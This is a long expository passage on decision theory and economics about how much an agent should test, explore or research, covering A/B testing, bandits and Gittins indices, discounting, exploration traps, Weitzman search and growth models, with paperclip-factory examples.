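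The square root comes from averaging over cases where the treatments differ a lot and cases where they hardly differ. When the difference is large, even a small test usually shows which treatment is better. When it is tiny, the test may well favor the worse one, but choosing it loses little per unit. Feit and Berman show that the total expected loss, compared with perfect information, grows no faster than √N. They find the same rate for Thompson sampling, a method that keeps shifting units towards the treatment that looks better as results come in. Learning during production can reduce the loss, but in this model it doesn't change how the loss grows with scale.

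### When the size of the difference is unknown

Feit and Berman's marketer has a definite probability distribution for how much the treatments differ. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, ask what an agent can conclude without one. The agent tests m of its N units, half with each treatment, and gives the remaining units whichever treatment did better in the test. Its regret is the expected shortfall compared with giving every unit the better treatment. Half of the tested units always add to this regret because they get the worse treatment, and the untested units add to it if the test picks the wrong one.

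Kawato and Sakaguchi call a test size admissible if no other size does at least as well for every true difference and noise level, and better for some. They prove, using a normal approximation, that the admissible sizes are exactly those up to a third of the population. A test on half the population always has more regret than a test on a third, so an agent that knows nothing about the treatments can rule out testing half, but it can't rule out any size up to a third.

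The limit comes from cases where the difference is so small relative to the noise that even a large test is only slightly better than guessing. The advantage over guessing then rises roughly with √m, and only the N − m untested units benefit, so the total gain is proportional to (N − m) × √m, which is largest when m is N/3. The same calculation earlier gave a best research share of a/(1 + a), and here a is one half. Feit and Berman's formula approaches the same limit when s/σ is very large, which is why their smallest population has a test share of 30 percent.

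So N/3 is an upper limit, and the best test is often far smaller. Kawato and Sakaguchi calculate the best test size for different signal-to-noise ratios. This ratio is the difference between the treatments divided by a measure of how much individual results vary.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Population of 500 | Population of 5,000 | Population of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 165 (33.0%) | 1,553 (31.1%) | 5,184 (25.9%) |
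| 0.10 | 141 (28.2%) | 655 (13.1%) | 1,115 (5.6%) |
| 0.50 | 38 (7.6%) | 71 (1.4%) | 91 (0.5%) |

In the bottom row, a population forty times larger needs little more than twice as many test units. This is close to the logarithmic growth that Moscarini and Smith found, as expected, because an agent that knows the size of the difference only has to find out its direction. In the top row, the test grows almost in proportion to the population at first, but more slowly by the time the population reaches 20,000.

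For the tested share to stay constant, the signal-to-noise ratio must fall as the population grows. If the population is a hundred times larger, the ratio must be ten times smaller. Kawato and Sakaguchi's result is therefore compatible with proportional growth but does not predict it. An agent that grew could choose to investigate smaller and smaller differences, and it might have reason to test up to a third of its units for each one. But Feit and Berman's distribution already includes arbitrarily small differences, and the best test size in their model still grows only with the square root of the population. Proportional testing would become a reasonable policy only if the agent met mostly tiny differences or could say nothing about their likely size.

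Kawato and Sakaguchi also run simulations based on a randomized trial of job training in the United States. Training raised earnings over 30 months by about $356 net of its cost, while individual earnings had a standard deviation of more than $16,000, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.015. With a population of 20,000, a test on a third of the people picked the worse policy in 18.7 percent of simulations, and a test on two thirds did so in 10.6 percent. The larger test still lost more of what was at stake, 36.1 percent compared with 28.2 percent, because so many people received the worse policy during the test. Their formula gives a best test size of about 29 percent of this population. For a population of 100 million, it gives about 120,000 people, or 0.12 percent, even though the effect is just as hard to detect.

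The one-third limit applies to a single choice between two treatments. If the agent chooses separately for different kinds of unit, it has more to estimate and may learn more slowly, which lowers the limit because each additional unit tested adds little to what the agent knows. For example, the limit is a fifth when the agent's errors shrink with the fourth root of the sample size instead of the square root. With three or more treatments, the limit can disappear. If the treatments' results vary by even slightly different amounts, Kawato and Sakaguchi cannot rule out any test size without further information. If the results all vary equally, a limit exists but is above a third. An agent with many options may therefore have reason to test more of its holdings than the two-treatment case suggests.

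### The stakes below which an agent learns nothing

These growth rates describe agents that already have reason to gather some evidence, but a small amount of evidence can be worth nothing. In the earlier choice between method A, which yields 100 paperclips a period, and method B, which is equally likely to yield 80 or 130, the agent prefers B unless the chance that B yields 130 falls below 40 percent. A test that is right 60 percent of the time or less cannot lower it that far, so it has no value. Above 60 percent, each percentage point of accuracy adds a quarter of a paperclip a period to the test's value.

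Tests that are worthless individually can also be valuable together. If two 60 percent tests both come out against B, the chance that B is good falls to about 31 percent and the agent switches to A. This makes the pair worth 1.2 paperclips per factory per period. Suppose each test costs 60 paperclips, and the agent must order all its tests at once before running the chosen method for one period in all its factories. It orders none if it has fewer than 100 factories and two if it has slightly more than 100, but it never orders exactly one, however many factories it has.

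In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the agent has none. Information that is useful in larger amounts must therefore have increasing returns at first. According to *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001), this means that agents don't buy small quantities of information, their demand for it jumps when the price crosses certain levels, and they tend to specialize in producing it.

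Chade and Schlee also examine when the result holds. As the amount of information rises from zero, the probabilities of the signals must change smoothly, and the agent's choice must change continuously from a single action that it would take whatever the signal. The second condition fails if the agent is initially undecided between two actions, because the slightest hint is enough to break the tie. The result can also fail if a little information means a small chance of proof. In one of their examples, a signal can appear in only one of two states, so seeing it proves which state is true, and even a small chance of seeing it has value.

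It is unclear how often the conditions hold. Chade and Schlee call them "fairly strong" in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information* (2000). In their later paper, they add that increasing returns are hard to exclude from any very general model, and give an example in which each additional observation is worth more than the one before. Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte, in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007), find a condition that depends only on the kind of information available. When it holds, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value to every agent, whatever its goal.

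Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that the result depends on how one measures an amount of information. He measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move the agent's beliefs, and lets the agent choose the most useful experiment of each size. Each further amount of information is then never worth more than the one before, and the first small amount always has positive marginal value. In the example of the two methods, the agent would choose a 1 percent chance of a perfect test, worth a tenth of a paperclip a period, over a 55 percent test. If the agent instead gets the least useful experiment of each size, Whitmeyer finds that a small enough amount is worth nothing for almost any initial beliefs.

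Whether an agent can avoid increasing returns therefore depends on what research it can buy. It usually can't pay for 1 percent of a particle accelerator and get a 1 percent chance of the results. Whitmeyer's measure doesn't remove the threshold, because the agent still has to pay for the first small amount of research. If a 1 percent chance of a perfect test costs 6 paperclips, an agent that will run the chosen method for one period in fewer than 60 factories has no reason to buy it.

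What an agent already knows can create a threshold as well. In the furnace problem, suppose the agent starts with an estimate of the best temperature whose error has standard deviation τ, and that the estimate and the measurements both have normally distributed errors. The estimate is then worth as much as σ²/τ² measurements, and the agent should buy

n = σ√(V/c) − σ²/τ²,

or none if this is negative. With σ and c at one and τ at a tenth, the estimate replaces 100 measurements. An agent with up to 10,000 uses buys nothing, while one with a million buys 900. With a billion uses it buys 31,523, nearly as many as an agent that started with no idea of the right temperature.

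As an agent grows, more questions become worth investigating. A workshop with ten furnaces can reasonably ignore a slight effect of humidity on its output, while an agent with a billion furnaces may gain by measuring it. So the agent's total demand for evidence can grow faster than its demand on any one question. How much faster depends on how many small questions remain unanswered and how much each answer would improve production.

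## How patience changes the reason to learn

Feit and Berman's marketer runs one test and then acts on the result. Many agents learn more gradually, by using something and seeing how well it works. Trying a doubtful method may lower output now, but what the agent learns helps it later, so its willingness to try depends partly on its patience. Patient agents explore more and are less likely to abandon a good option too soon, though they may still not find the best one. Patience makes little difference when findings soon go out of date or a single bad trial could leave the agent unable to continue.

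### The price of an untried option

The standard model is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. In each period the agent pulls one of two arms and receives a payoff, and it learns about an arm only by pulling it. *Bandit Problems*, Bergemann and Välimäki's survey of the model's uses in economics, describes a trade-off between exploration (trying each arm to find the best) and exploitation (playing the arm that currently looks best).

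Suppose one arm is a familiar machine that makes a paperclip with a known probability each period. The other is a new machine whose success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely (a uniform prior). Its expected success rate is one half, but an agent that looks ahead will value it at more than that, because the agent can keep using the new machine if it works well and go back to the old one if it doesn't.

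The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins introduced, is the highest price per pull that is still worth paying to keep playing an arm, according to *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit with a Continuous Payoff* (2026). To calculate it, one considers every possible rule for when to stop pulling the arm. For each rule, one divides the expected discounted payoff up to the stopping point by the expected discounted number of pulls. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* defines the index as the highest ratio that any rule achieves.

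One simple rule is to stop at the first failure. With a uniform prior, the chance of n successes in a row is 1/(n + 1), and the ratio is 1/γ + 1/ln(1 − γ). The best rule does slightly better because it continues after some failures.

| Discount factor | Ratio if the agent stops at the first failure | Gittins index of the untried machine | Premium over its average of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.557 | 0.559 | 0.059 |
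| 0.9 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.203 |
| 0.99 | 0.793 | 0.870 | 0.370 |

The most patient of these agents would rather try the new machine than use one it knows works 86 percent of the time, while the least patient would prefer a familiar machine that works 56 percent of the time to the new one.

The premium shrinks as the agent learns. *Gittens Index* (2019), a glossary entry on Statistics.com, reproduces some of Gittins's 1979 values for a discount factor of 0.75, with the uniform prior counted as one success and one failure. The index falls from 0.621 for an untried machine to 0.576 after one observed success and one observed failure, and to 0.555 after two of each, although the average stays at one half. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* reports a similar pattern for arms with normally distributed payoffs, where greater initial uncertainty never lowers the index.

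For very patient agents, the index is approximately the γ-quantile of the agent's belief about an arm's average payoff, as *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (Russo, 2019) proves for arms with normally distributed payoffs. At γ = 0.999, this is the value that the agent thinks the average has only a 0.1 percent chance of exceeding. If the agent's best guess is 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the quantile is about 131 at γ = 0.999 and 137 at γ = 0.9999. An agent this patient judges an untried option by how good it could plausibly be, but making its horizon ten times longer raises the index by only a few percent.

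### Settling on the worse option

Gittins proved that an agent with an infinite future and a constant discount factor does best by always choosing the option with the highest index. When one option has a known payoff, the rule in *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) is to experiment with the unknown option as long as its index is above that payoff, and otherwise to avoid it.

Once the agent begins to avoid an option, it receives no more evidence about it, so the option's index stays the same and the agent never goes back. Suppose the familiar machine works 60 percent of the time and the agent's discount factor is 0.75. The agent tries the new machine, whose index is 0.621. If the first pull fails, the index drops to 0.426 and the agent returns to the old machine permanently. A new machine that works 90 percent of the time would be abandoned this way one time in ten, even though the agent made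 no error in reasoning.

In a 1974 model by the economist Michael Rothschild, a shop that discounts future profits doesn't know how demand depends on price. Even if it experiments optimally among a finite set of prices, it may end up charging the wrong one for good. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, study a more general bandit model, in which discounting again leads an optimal agent to stop learning before it knows which arm is best. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, prove that a discounting agent's beliefs eventually settle under general conditions, but that the best strategy leads them to the truth only in some cases.

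An agent can also get stuck on an action that reveals nothing. Suppose a machine's best speed is equally likely to be one notch above or below its present setting. Average output is 100 at the best speed and falls with the square of the distance from it, so the present setting averages 99 in either case, and watching the machine run there never reveals which way to turn the dial. The agent could turn the dial a little and compare, but output varies randomly from period to period, with a standard deviation of 10. A smaller turn loses less output but reveals less in about the same proportion, so it doesn't reduce the output lost for a given amount of information. The agent has reason to turn the dial only if γ/(1 − γ) is greater than one sixteenth of the variance of the noise, which here means a discount factor γ above about 0.86. With a lower discount factor, it keeps the present setting forever.

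### Why patient agents make this mistake less often

The chance of giving up too early is easy to calculate when one success settles the matter. Suppose method A yields 100 a period. Method B is worthless with probability one half. Otherwise it has a 20 percent chance of yielding 1,000 in any period, for an average of 200. One success proves that B is good, while each failure makes the agent less confident. The agent should keep trying B as long as it gives B a probability of being good above

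5/(10 + γ/(1 − γ)).

| Discount factor | Failures before the agent gives up | Chance of giving up on B if B is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 14 | 4.4% |
| 0.999 | 24 | 0.5% |

A mistaken return to A loses 100 a period on average, and a patient agent cares about more of those periods, so it continues trials until the chance of a mistake is small. The number of trials grows by only about ten each time the effective horizon becomes ten times longer. This growth is logarithmic because the agent has only two possibilities to tell apart, and Moscarini and Smith found the same pattern for rising stakes, for a similar reason. Even the agent with γ = 0.999 spends at most 24 periods of its 1,000-period effective horizon on trials.

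Large stakes can make up for a lack of patience. If an agent has a thousand factories, it can try B in one of them while the others continue with A. Each failed trial loses no more than it would with a single factory, but a success improves production in all of them. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a thousand factories would be willing to run 24 trials, as many as an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 and a single factory.

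Sometimes a discounting agent never gives up, because its options are related in a way that always leaves it something worth trying. Suppose it has two untried methods like B and knows that exactly one is good. Each failure of one makes the other more promising, so at least one method always has a probability of one half or more of being good. Any agent that cares at all about the future will keep trying until it finds the good one. Klein (2010) studies a game with this structure, where two players each have a safe option and two risky ones of opposite quality. In all equilibria of a certain well-behaved kind, learning is complete if and only if the stakes exceed a threshold.

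An agent that doesn't discount the future has the strongest reason to keep testing its options. Suppose it is about to settle on A but thinks there is a probability q that B is better by d per period. If it settles, it expects to lose qd in every future period, and the total grows without limit. A finite series of trials causes only a finite loss, so another series is always worth running as long as q is above zero. This reasoning requires that the agent can always return to an option, that the options don't change, and that trials with finite losses continue to provide evidence. It doesn't cover a trial that might destroy the agent, for example, because the expected loss from that trial isn't finite.

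In 1991, the economists Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton, Christopher Harris and Bruno Jullien studied learning by experiment with more general sets of actions. They called learning adequate when it lets the agent obtain the highest payoff that the true state of the world allows, and found that whether this happens depends crucially on local features of the payoff function, such as its smoothness. Adequate learning can still leave large gaps in what the agent knows, because an agent that has shown A to be better than B doesn't need to know exactly how bad B is, or why.

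### Deadlines

A discounting agent with an infinite future always has the same amount of future ahead of it, while an agent with a fixed deadline has less each period and so gradually loses its reason to learn. In the example of methods A and B, suppose the agent weights every period equally and has T periods left. It should try B if it thinks the probability that B is good is above 5/(9 + T). If it puts that probability at 30 percent, a trial is worthwhile when at least 8 periods remain. At 10 percent it needs 42 periods, and at 1 percent it needs 492. A long future therefore makes an agent willing to try ideas that it considers very unlikely to work.

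Exploration should also come first. A trial gives up the same expected output whenever the agent runs it, but an early success is useful for longer. An agent that starts with even odds on B and has 100 periods to live will try it up to 14 times, all at the beginning. If it hears of B only when ten periods remain, it will try B at most four times. In the last period, information has no value, so the agent picks the method with the higher average.

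Following the Gittins index is no longer always optimal when there is a deadline. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) explains that every proof of the index theorem relies on an infinite horizon and a constant discount factor. It gives a two-period case where a version of the index adapted to deadlines explores too little, because it picks the option with the higher average when the agent should first try the more uncertain one. In the paper's simulations, this version performs almost as well as the optimal strategy, at least with two arms and short horizons.

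An agent that expects to be switched off on a particular date should explore at first and then stop. If it instead faces the same small risk of being switched off every day, its expected future never gets shorter, so an option worth trying today will still be worth trying next year, provided the agent has learned nothing about it in the meantime.

### When findings expire

So far, we have assumed that a fact stays true after the agent discovers it. This holds for the laws of physics but not for the location of the richest ore, because the agent will eventually dig that ore up. Suppose a finding raises output by one unit per period, and each period there is a probability h that the world changes and makes the finding useless. The finding is then worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)) in total.

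| Discount factor | Finding never expires | 1% chance of expiry each period | 10% chance of expiry each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

When findings have a 10 percent chance of expiring each period (h = 0.1), an agent with an effective horizon of 10,000 periods values them hardly more than an agent with a horizon of 100. A finding can never be worth more than 1/h periods of use, which is its average life, or 10 periods in this case. For perishable knowledge, an agent's horizon matters only if it is shorter than the life of the knowledge.

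When findings expire, each study is less valuable, but research can become a permanent activity. The study described earlier used resources equal to 500 units of output and raised production from 105 to 115 a period. If its result stays valid forever, a patient agent runs it only once. If the world changes every 100 periods, each study returns 1,000 units, so a patient agent repeats it after every change and permanently uses about 4.3 percent of its output on research. If the world changes every 40 periods, each study returns at most 400 units, and no agent should run it, however patient it is. The share of output used on research is therefore highest when findings last just long enough to recover the resources the study used.

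Change also gives agents a reason to reconsider what they once rejected. A method that failed a thousand periods ago may work now because the ore is different. Statisticians call such options restless bandits because they change even when nobody chooses them, and the index rule is generally not optimal for them. Some of the permanent mistakes Rothschild described would not be permanent in such a world, because agents would gradually become uncertain again about the options they neglect.

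### Bostrom's note on discounting

Bostrom argues in a footnote that discounting the future need not eventually stop an agent from expanding into space. He considers an agent that discounts exponentially but can gain resources only at a polynomial rate, because nothing travels faster than light. The present value of resources obtained in the far future approaches zero, but so does the present cost of obtaining them. If the agent sends out one more probe 100 million years from now, discounting reduces both the cost of the probe and the value of what it gathers.

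This is correct for probes. Suppose launching a probe uses resources worth c and brings in resources worth b after d periods. At t periods before launch, their discounted values are γᵗc and γᵗ⁺ᵈb. The factor γᵗ cancels, so the launch is worthwhile whenever γᵈb is greater than c, however far off it is. Bostrom mentions that the discounts on resources used and gained match only up to a constant factor, which here is γᵈ. For a probe built at the frontier from material the agent gathered shortly before, d may be small enough to ignore.

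The main obstacle to research is often the delay before it yields anything. Suppose a project takes one unit of resources a period for 500 periods and then yields b units a period forever. It is worthwhile only if b is greater than γ⁻⁵⁰⁰ − 1.

| Discount factor | Yield per period that justifies the project |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 × 10²² |
| 0.99 | 151 |
| 0.999 | 0.65 |
| 0.9999 | 0.05 |

These figures are the same whether the agent starts the project today or in a million years. Later costs do shrink, as Bostrom says, but only as valued today. When the agent starts the project, it still faces 500 periods of costs before receiving anything. His note therefore implies that an agent that would accept the project now would also accept it later. Likewise, an agent that rejects the project now will reject it later if nothing else has changed.

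An agent that keeps expanding despite discounting can end up doing research that discounting ruled out when it was small. If a finding takes 500 periods of work and adds 0.2 units a period at every site, an agent with one site and a discount factor of 0.99 has no reason to look for it. After expanding to a thousand sites, the agent would gain 200 units a period from the same work, which is enough to justify it.

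### Priors and traps

An agent's initial beliefs also affect how much it explores. The untried machine was attractive because the agent thought it might be very good. An agent nearly certain that anything new will be disastrous has no reason to try it.

Leike and Hutter (2015) take this to an extreme in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They study AIXI, an idealized agent defined by Hutter, which gives some probability to every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. For any computable way of behaving, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that gives a high probability to a world that looks ordinary while the agent behaves that way, but never gives any reward again once the agent does anything else.

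Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the prior gives the punishing world a weight of about 99 percent. An agent that departs from the prescribed behaviour can expect at most about 0.0099 a period, so it continues if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never learns otherwise, because the punishing world and the ordinary one look exactly alike until it disobeys. In a bandit problem, it may stay forever with any arm that gives some reward. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent has to predict a sequence of bits and gets only a third of them right, though random guessing would get half right.

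Patience doesn't help this agent, since it expects the punishment to last forever. Leike and Hutter observe that if AIXI maximized only the next reward, the threat could not deter it and it would learn to predict the sequence. A longer horizon can therefore reduce exploration when an agent expects mistakes to be permanent.

How much this matters for real agents depends on how likely they are to have such beliefs. Leike and Hutter consider the priors they construct unnatural but find no satisfactory general way to exclude them. They also note an important exception, which is that a Bayesian agent does eventually learn to act optimally if every state can be reached again from every other and the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, connects the problem to environments in which an agent cannot recover from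 its mistakes. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than seems optimal under its beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which this kind of agent repeatedly picks a possible world at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

Extra exploration is dangerous if the traps are real. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Assuming that the true environment never offers nearly perfect rewards forever, they prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or become unable to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that cannot harm itself has usually lost many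 other abilities too.

The proof depends on the agent never being able to rule anything out completely. Suppose it has tried a sequence of actions a thousand times without benefit. Everything it has seen is still consistent with a computable world in which attempt 1,001 brings perfect rewards forever. To be sure of acting optimally in that world, it must try again, and the same argument applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37 percent chance of surviving a million attempts and less than a 0.005 percent chance of surviving ten million.

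These agents satisfy a far stricter guarantee than maximizing expected reward, which lets an agent leave some possibilities untested. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he realized he might be missing a great deal. Cohen and his co-authors propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a trusted mentor choose its actions. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, while deferring to the mentor less and less.

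An agent that maximizes expected reward may accept a considerable risk of ruin. Suppose method A yields 100 a period forever. Trying another method once has a probability q of ending all production, but otherwise lets the agent produce an average of 115 a period from then on. For a very patient agent, the trial is worthwhile if 115(1 − q) is greater than 100, which means a risk of up to about 13 percent. More patience hardly changes this limit, because a longer future increases the value of the discovery and the loss from ruin in the same proportion. If the trial is reversible, a longer future increases the possible gain but not the loss.

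Cohen and colleagues also give an example in which an ideal Bayesian agent rationally stops exploring even though there is no trap. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that this date will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has reason to try the doubtful action at the start, but if it tries in period 8 or later and gets nothing, it should never try again. More patient agents give up later, after a failed attempt in period 98 or later at a discount factor of 0.99, and in period 998 or later at 0.999. Even the most patient of these agents has up to a 1 in 1,001 chance of missing an action that would have given twice the reward forever.

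## When research finds new options

Feit and Berman's marketer and the player of a two-armed bandit both choose from options they already have, so evidence can only help them find the best one. An agent that invents a new option can gain far more. How much research it should do depends on how much each further year of research improves its production, and on whether the improvements ever run out.

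### Studying first and producing later

In a simple model, an agent has T years. It studies for the first t years and then produces A(t) paperclips a year until the end, so its total output is (T − t) × A(t). It has no reason to mix study with production, because an earlier discovery improves more of the production. The model leaves out losses during the wait, such as distant galaxies moving out of reach.

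One more year of study loses a year's output, A(t), and raises output in each of the remaining years by A′(t), the improvement that a year of study brings. The agent should therefore keep studying as long as

A′(t)/A(t) > 1/(T − t).

An agent with a hundred years left should stop studying when another year of study would raise its output by less than about 1 percent, while one with a million years left should continue until the improvement falls below about one part in a million.

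How long that takes depends on the shape of A. If A = tᵝ, the best study time is βT/(1 + β), a constant share of the agent's time and the same formula as for the agent that divided N units between research and production. If A = ln t, each doubling of study adds the same amount to output, and the best t satisfies t(1 + ln t) = T. If A = 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ, output approaches a ceiling of 1, and each year of study closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. When T is large, the best t is about ln(kT)/k, so it grows only with the logarithm of the horizon. The table uses β = 0.5 and k = 0.1.

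| Returns to study | Best study time if T = 100 years | Best study time if T = 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| A = tᵝ | 33 years (33%) | 333,333 years (33%) |
| A = ln t | 24 years (24%) | 81,000 years (8%) |
| A = 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ | 22 years (22%) | 115 years (0.01%) |

The three agents behave much alike over a century, but over a million years one of them spends nearly three thousand times as long on research as another. All three do more research when they have more time, though only the first keeps spending the same share of its time on it.

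The share approaches 100 percent only if the returns do not diminish. If every year of study raises output by the same percentage g, so that A = eᵍᵗ, the agent should study for all but the last 1/g years. At 2 percent a year, the agent should study for 50 years out of a hundred, or all but the last 50 years out of a million.

An agent that discounts an endless future at rate r should study until A′(t)/A(t) falls to r. If A(t) = tᵝ, it should stop at t = β/r.

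| Discount rate | A = tᵝ | A = ln t | A = 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 years | 9 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 500 years | 190 years | 46 years |
| 0.001% | 50,000 years | 10,800 years | 92 years |

The shape of the curve of returns to research matters a great deal to a very patient agent, though it hardly matters at ordinary rates of interest. A claim about how much science such an agent would do therefore depends mostly on what one assumes about returns to research far beyond anything people have tried.

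### Choosing which ideas to pursue

These curves treat research as a single activity, but an agent usually has many possible projects with different prospects. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) worked out which to try first and when to stop. In his model, each project is a closed box with an unknown reward inside. Opening a box costs a known amount of money and takes a known amount of time, and the agent can keep only the best reward it finds.

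In his example, an organisation wants a cheaper way to make a product. Developing the alpha technology costs 15 and takes one period, and it will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Developing omega costs 20 and takes two periods, and it will save 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Alpha is also quicker and less risky, yet the organisation should develop omega first, because the expected value is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. The organisation need not develop alpha if omega succeeds, and can still develop it if omega fails.

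Weitzman's rule gives every box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it and opening the box with that reward to fall back on. The reservation price is about 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha. The agent should open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once it holds a reward above the reservation price of every unopened box.

If a project costs c, yields R with probability p and otherwise yields nothing, and delay doesn't matter, its reservation price is R − c/p. More generally, the price depends only on the cost, the delay and the chance of a high reward. How badly a project might turn out doesn't affect its place in the order, because the agent would discard a bad result. Spreading the possible rewards more widely around the same average therefore raises the price, and projects with a small chance of a large reward often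 belong early in the order.

Patience strengthens the case for long shots even more if they take longer to develop. Raising the interest rate in Weitzman's example from 10 to 11 percent lowers omega's reservation price to 54.1 and alpha's to 54.8, so the organisation should start with alpha instead of omega. Weitzman notes that a chance of a catastrophic accident that ends the search can enter the formula in the same way as a delay.

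The rule assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others and that no new boxes appear. Research often breaks both assumptions. A failed alloy may rule out a whole family of alloys, while a new microscope may open up projects nobody had thought of. Weitzman lists both assumptions among the model's limitations and warns that his rule does not readily generalize.

### Whether better ideas keep turning up

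Suppose an agent can test as many ideas as it likes, all drawn from the same distribution. Each test uses c paperclips, and the agent will use its best idea V times. Under Weitzman's rule, the agent keeps testing until it expects one more test to gain no more paperclips than the test uses. The number of tests depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how common very good ideas are.

The quality of ideas might have a maximum, for example if each idea is equally likely to yield anything between 0 and 1 paperclip per use. Its distribution might instead have a thin tail, such as an exponential distribution with an average of 1, where each additional paperclip of yield makes an idea about 2.7 times rarer. Or it might have a fat tail, such as a Pareto distribution where ideas at least twice as good as the present one are four times rarer, however good the present one is. The table gives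 the expected number of tests and, in brackets, the paperclips used for testing as a share of the total yield.

| Distribution of ideas | V/c = 100 | V/c = 10,000 | V/c = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum quality | 7 (7.6%) | 71 (0.7%) | 707 (0.07%) |
| Thin tail | 100 (18%) | 10,000 (9.8%) | 1 million (6.7%) |
| Fat tail | 10,000 (50%) | 100 million (50%) | 1 trillion (50%) |

In the bottom row, the agent spends half of everything it will ever gain on the search, and it must do so before it finds anything. The row therefore applies only to an agent that can borrow on a huge scale. The study-then-produce model applies to an agent limited to its own time. The expected value of the best of N ideas from this fat-tailed source is proportional to √N, which gives A = √t and a research share of one third. Ideas from the thin-tailed source give roughly the logarithmic curve.

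If ideas have a maximum quality, the best of N ideas yields N/(N + 1) on average. An agent that tests one idea a year should then spend about 999 of its million years on research, compared with 115 on the other curve with a ceiling. Both are tiny shares of its time, although the first is almost nine times the second.

Long-run economic growth offers some evidence about the tail. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, wanted to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold over four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant. In his model, researchers draw new production techniques from probability distributions, and breakthroughs become rarer as technology advances. Continued productivity growth restricts the shape of the distribution, and a Pareto distribution meets the restriction. Productivity growth is then proportional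 to the growth of accumulated research. With a thin tail, the same increase in research would have produced slower and slower growth. Kortum also infers from the rise in research effort that its return had not fallen, even though advances had become harder. That is possible if each breakthrough is worth more than the last, for example because a larger economy uses it.

The tail also affects how thoroughly an agent should test each idea. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies a firm with many possible innovations and a limited number of users to test them on. If the tail is not too fat, the firm should run a few large experiments. If it is very fat, the firm should run many small ones, because most of the value comes from rare successes so large that even a small experiment reveals them. An earlier draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018),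 places the dividing line at whether the third moment of the distribution (the average cube of an innovation's value) is finite. When it is infinite, the first small amount of testing is extremely valuable, which is the opposite of the Radner-Stiglitz result.

The draft analyses about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, where the average test involved about 20 million users. It finds a tail so fat that the variance appears to be infinite, with an estimated tail index between 1 and 2, and concludes that Bing should test more ideas on fewer users each. If an agent could use only the best of its ideas, that index would correspond to β between 0.5 and 1, and a research share between a third and a half. But Bing can use every improvement it finds, so its gains may add up even faster. The experiments also cannot show how far the tail continues, because a distribution may look like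 a Pareto distribution across every innovation that anyone has tried and still have a maximum.

### The research share in a growing economy

The study-then-produce agent never gains any resources. An agent that expands has more to spend on research each year, and its discoveries apply to a growing amount of production. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of this kind in 1995. In its simplest form, the yearly improvement in productivity is

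θRA¹⁻ᵇ,

where A is productivity, R is research effort, θ is a constant, and b measures how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. If b is above zero, a constant research effort produces slower and slower percentage growth. If research effort grows at n percent a year, productivity settles at a growth rate of n/b percent.

An earlier model by Paul Romer set b at zero, so a fixed number of researchers could keep percentage growth constant forever. This gives the exponential curve, on which a patient agent puts nearly everything into research. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) quotes Romer's view in 1990 that recent history gave no reason to think research opportunities were diminishing. Jones adopted a positive b because the number of researchers had grown substantially without a matching rise in economic growth.

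The best research share in Jones's model follows from a small change in effort. Suppose productivity grows at rate g, and an agent devotes a share s of its resources to research and the rest to production. If it raises its research effort by 1 percent for a year, that year's productivity gain is 1 percent larger than it would have been. The resulting lead fades at a rate of bg a year, because the agent has already used up some of the easier discoveries. The agent also discounts the future at rate r, while its output grows at rate G. The extra research pays for itself exactly when

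s/(1 − s) = g/(r − G + bg).

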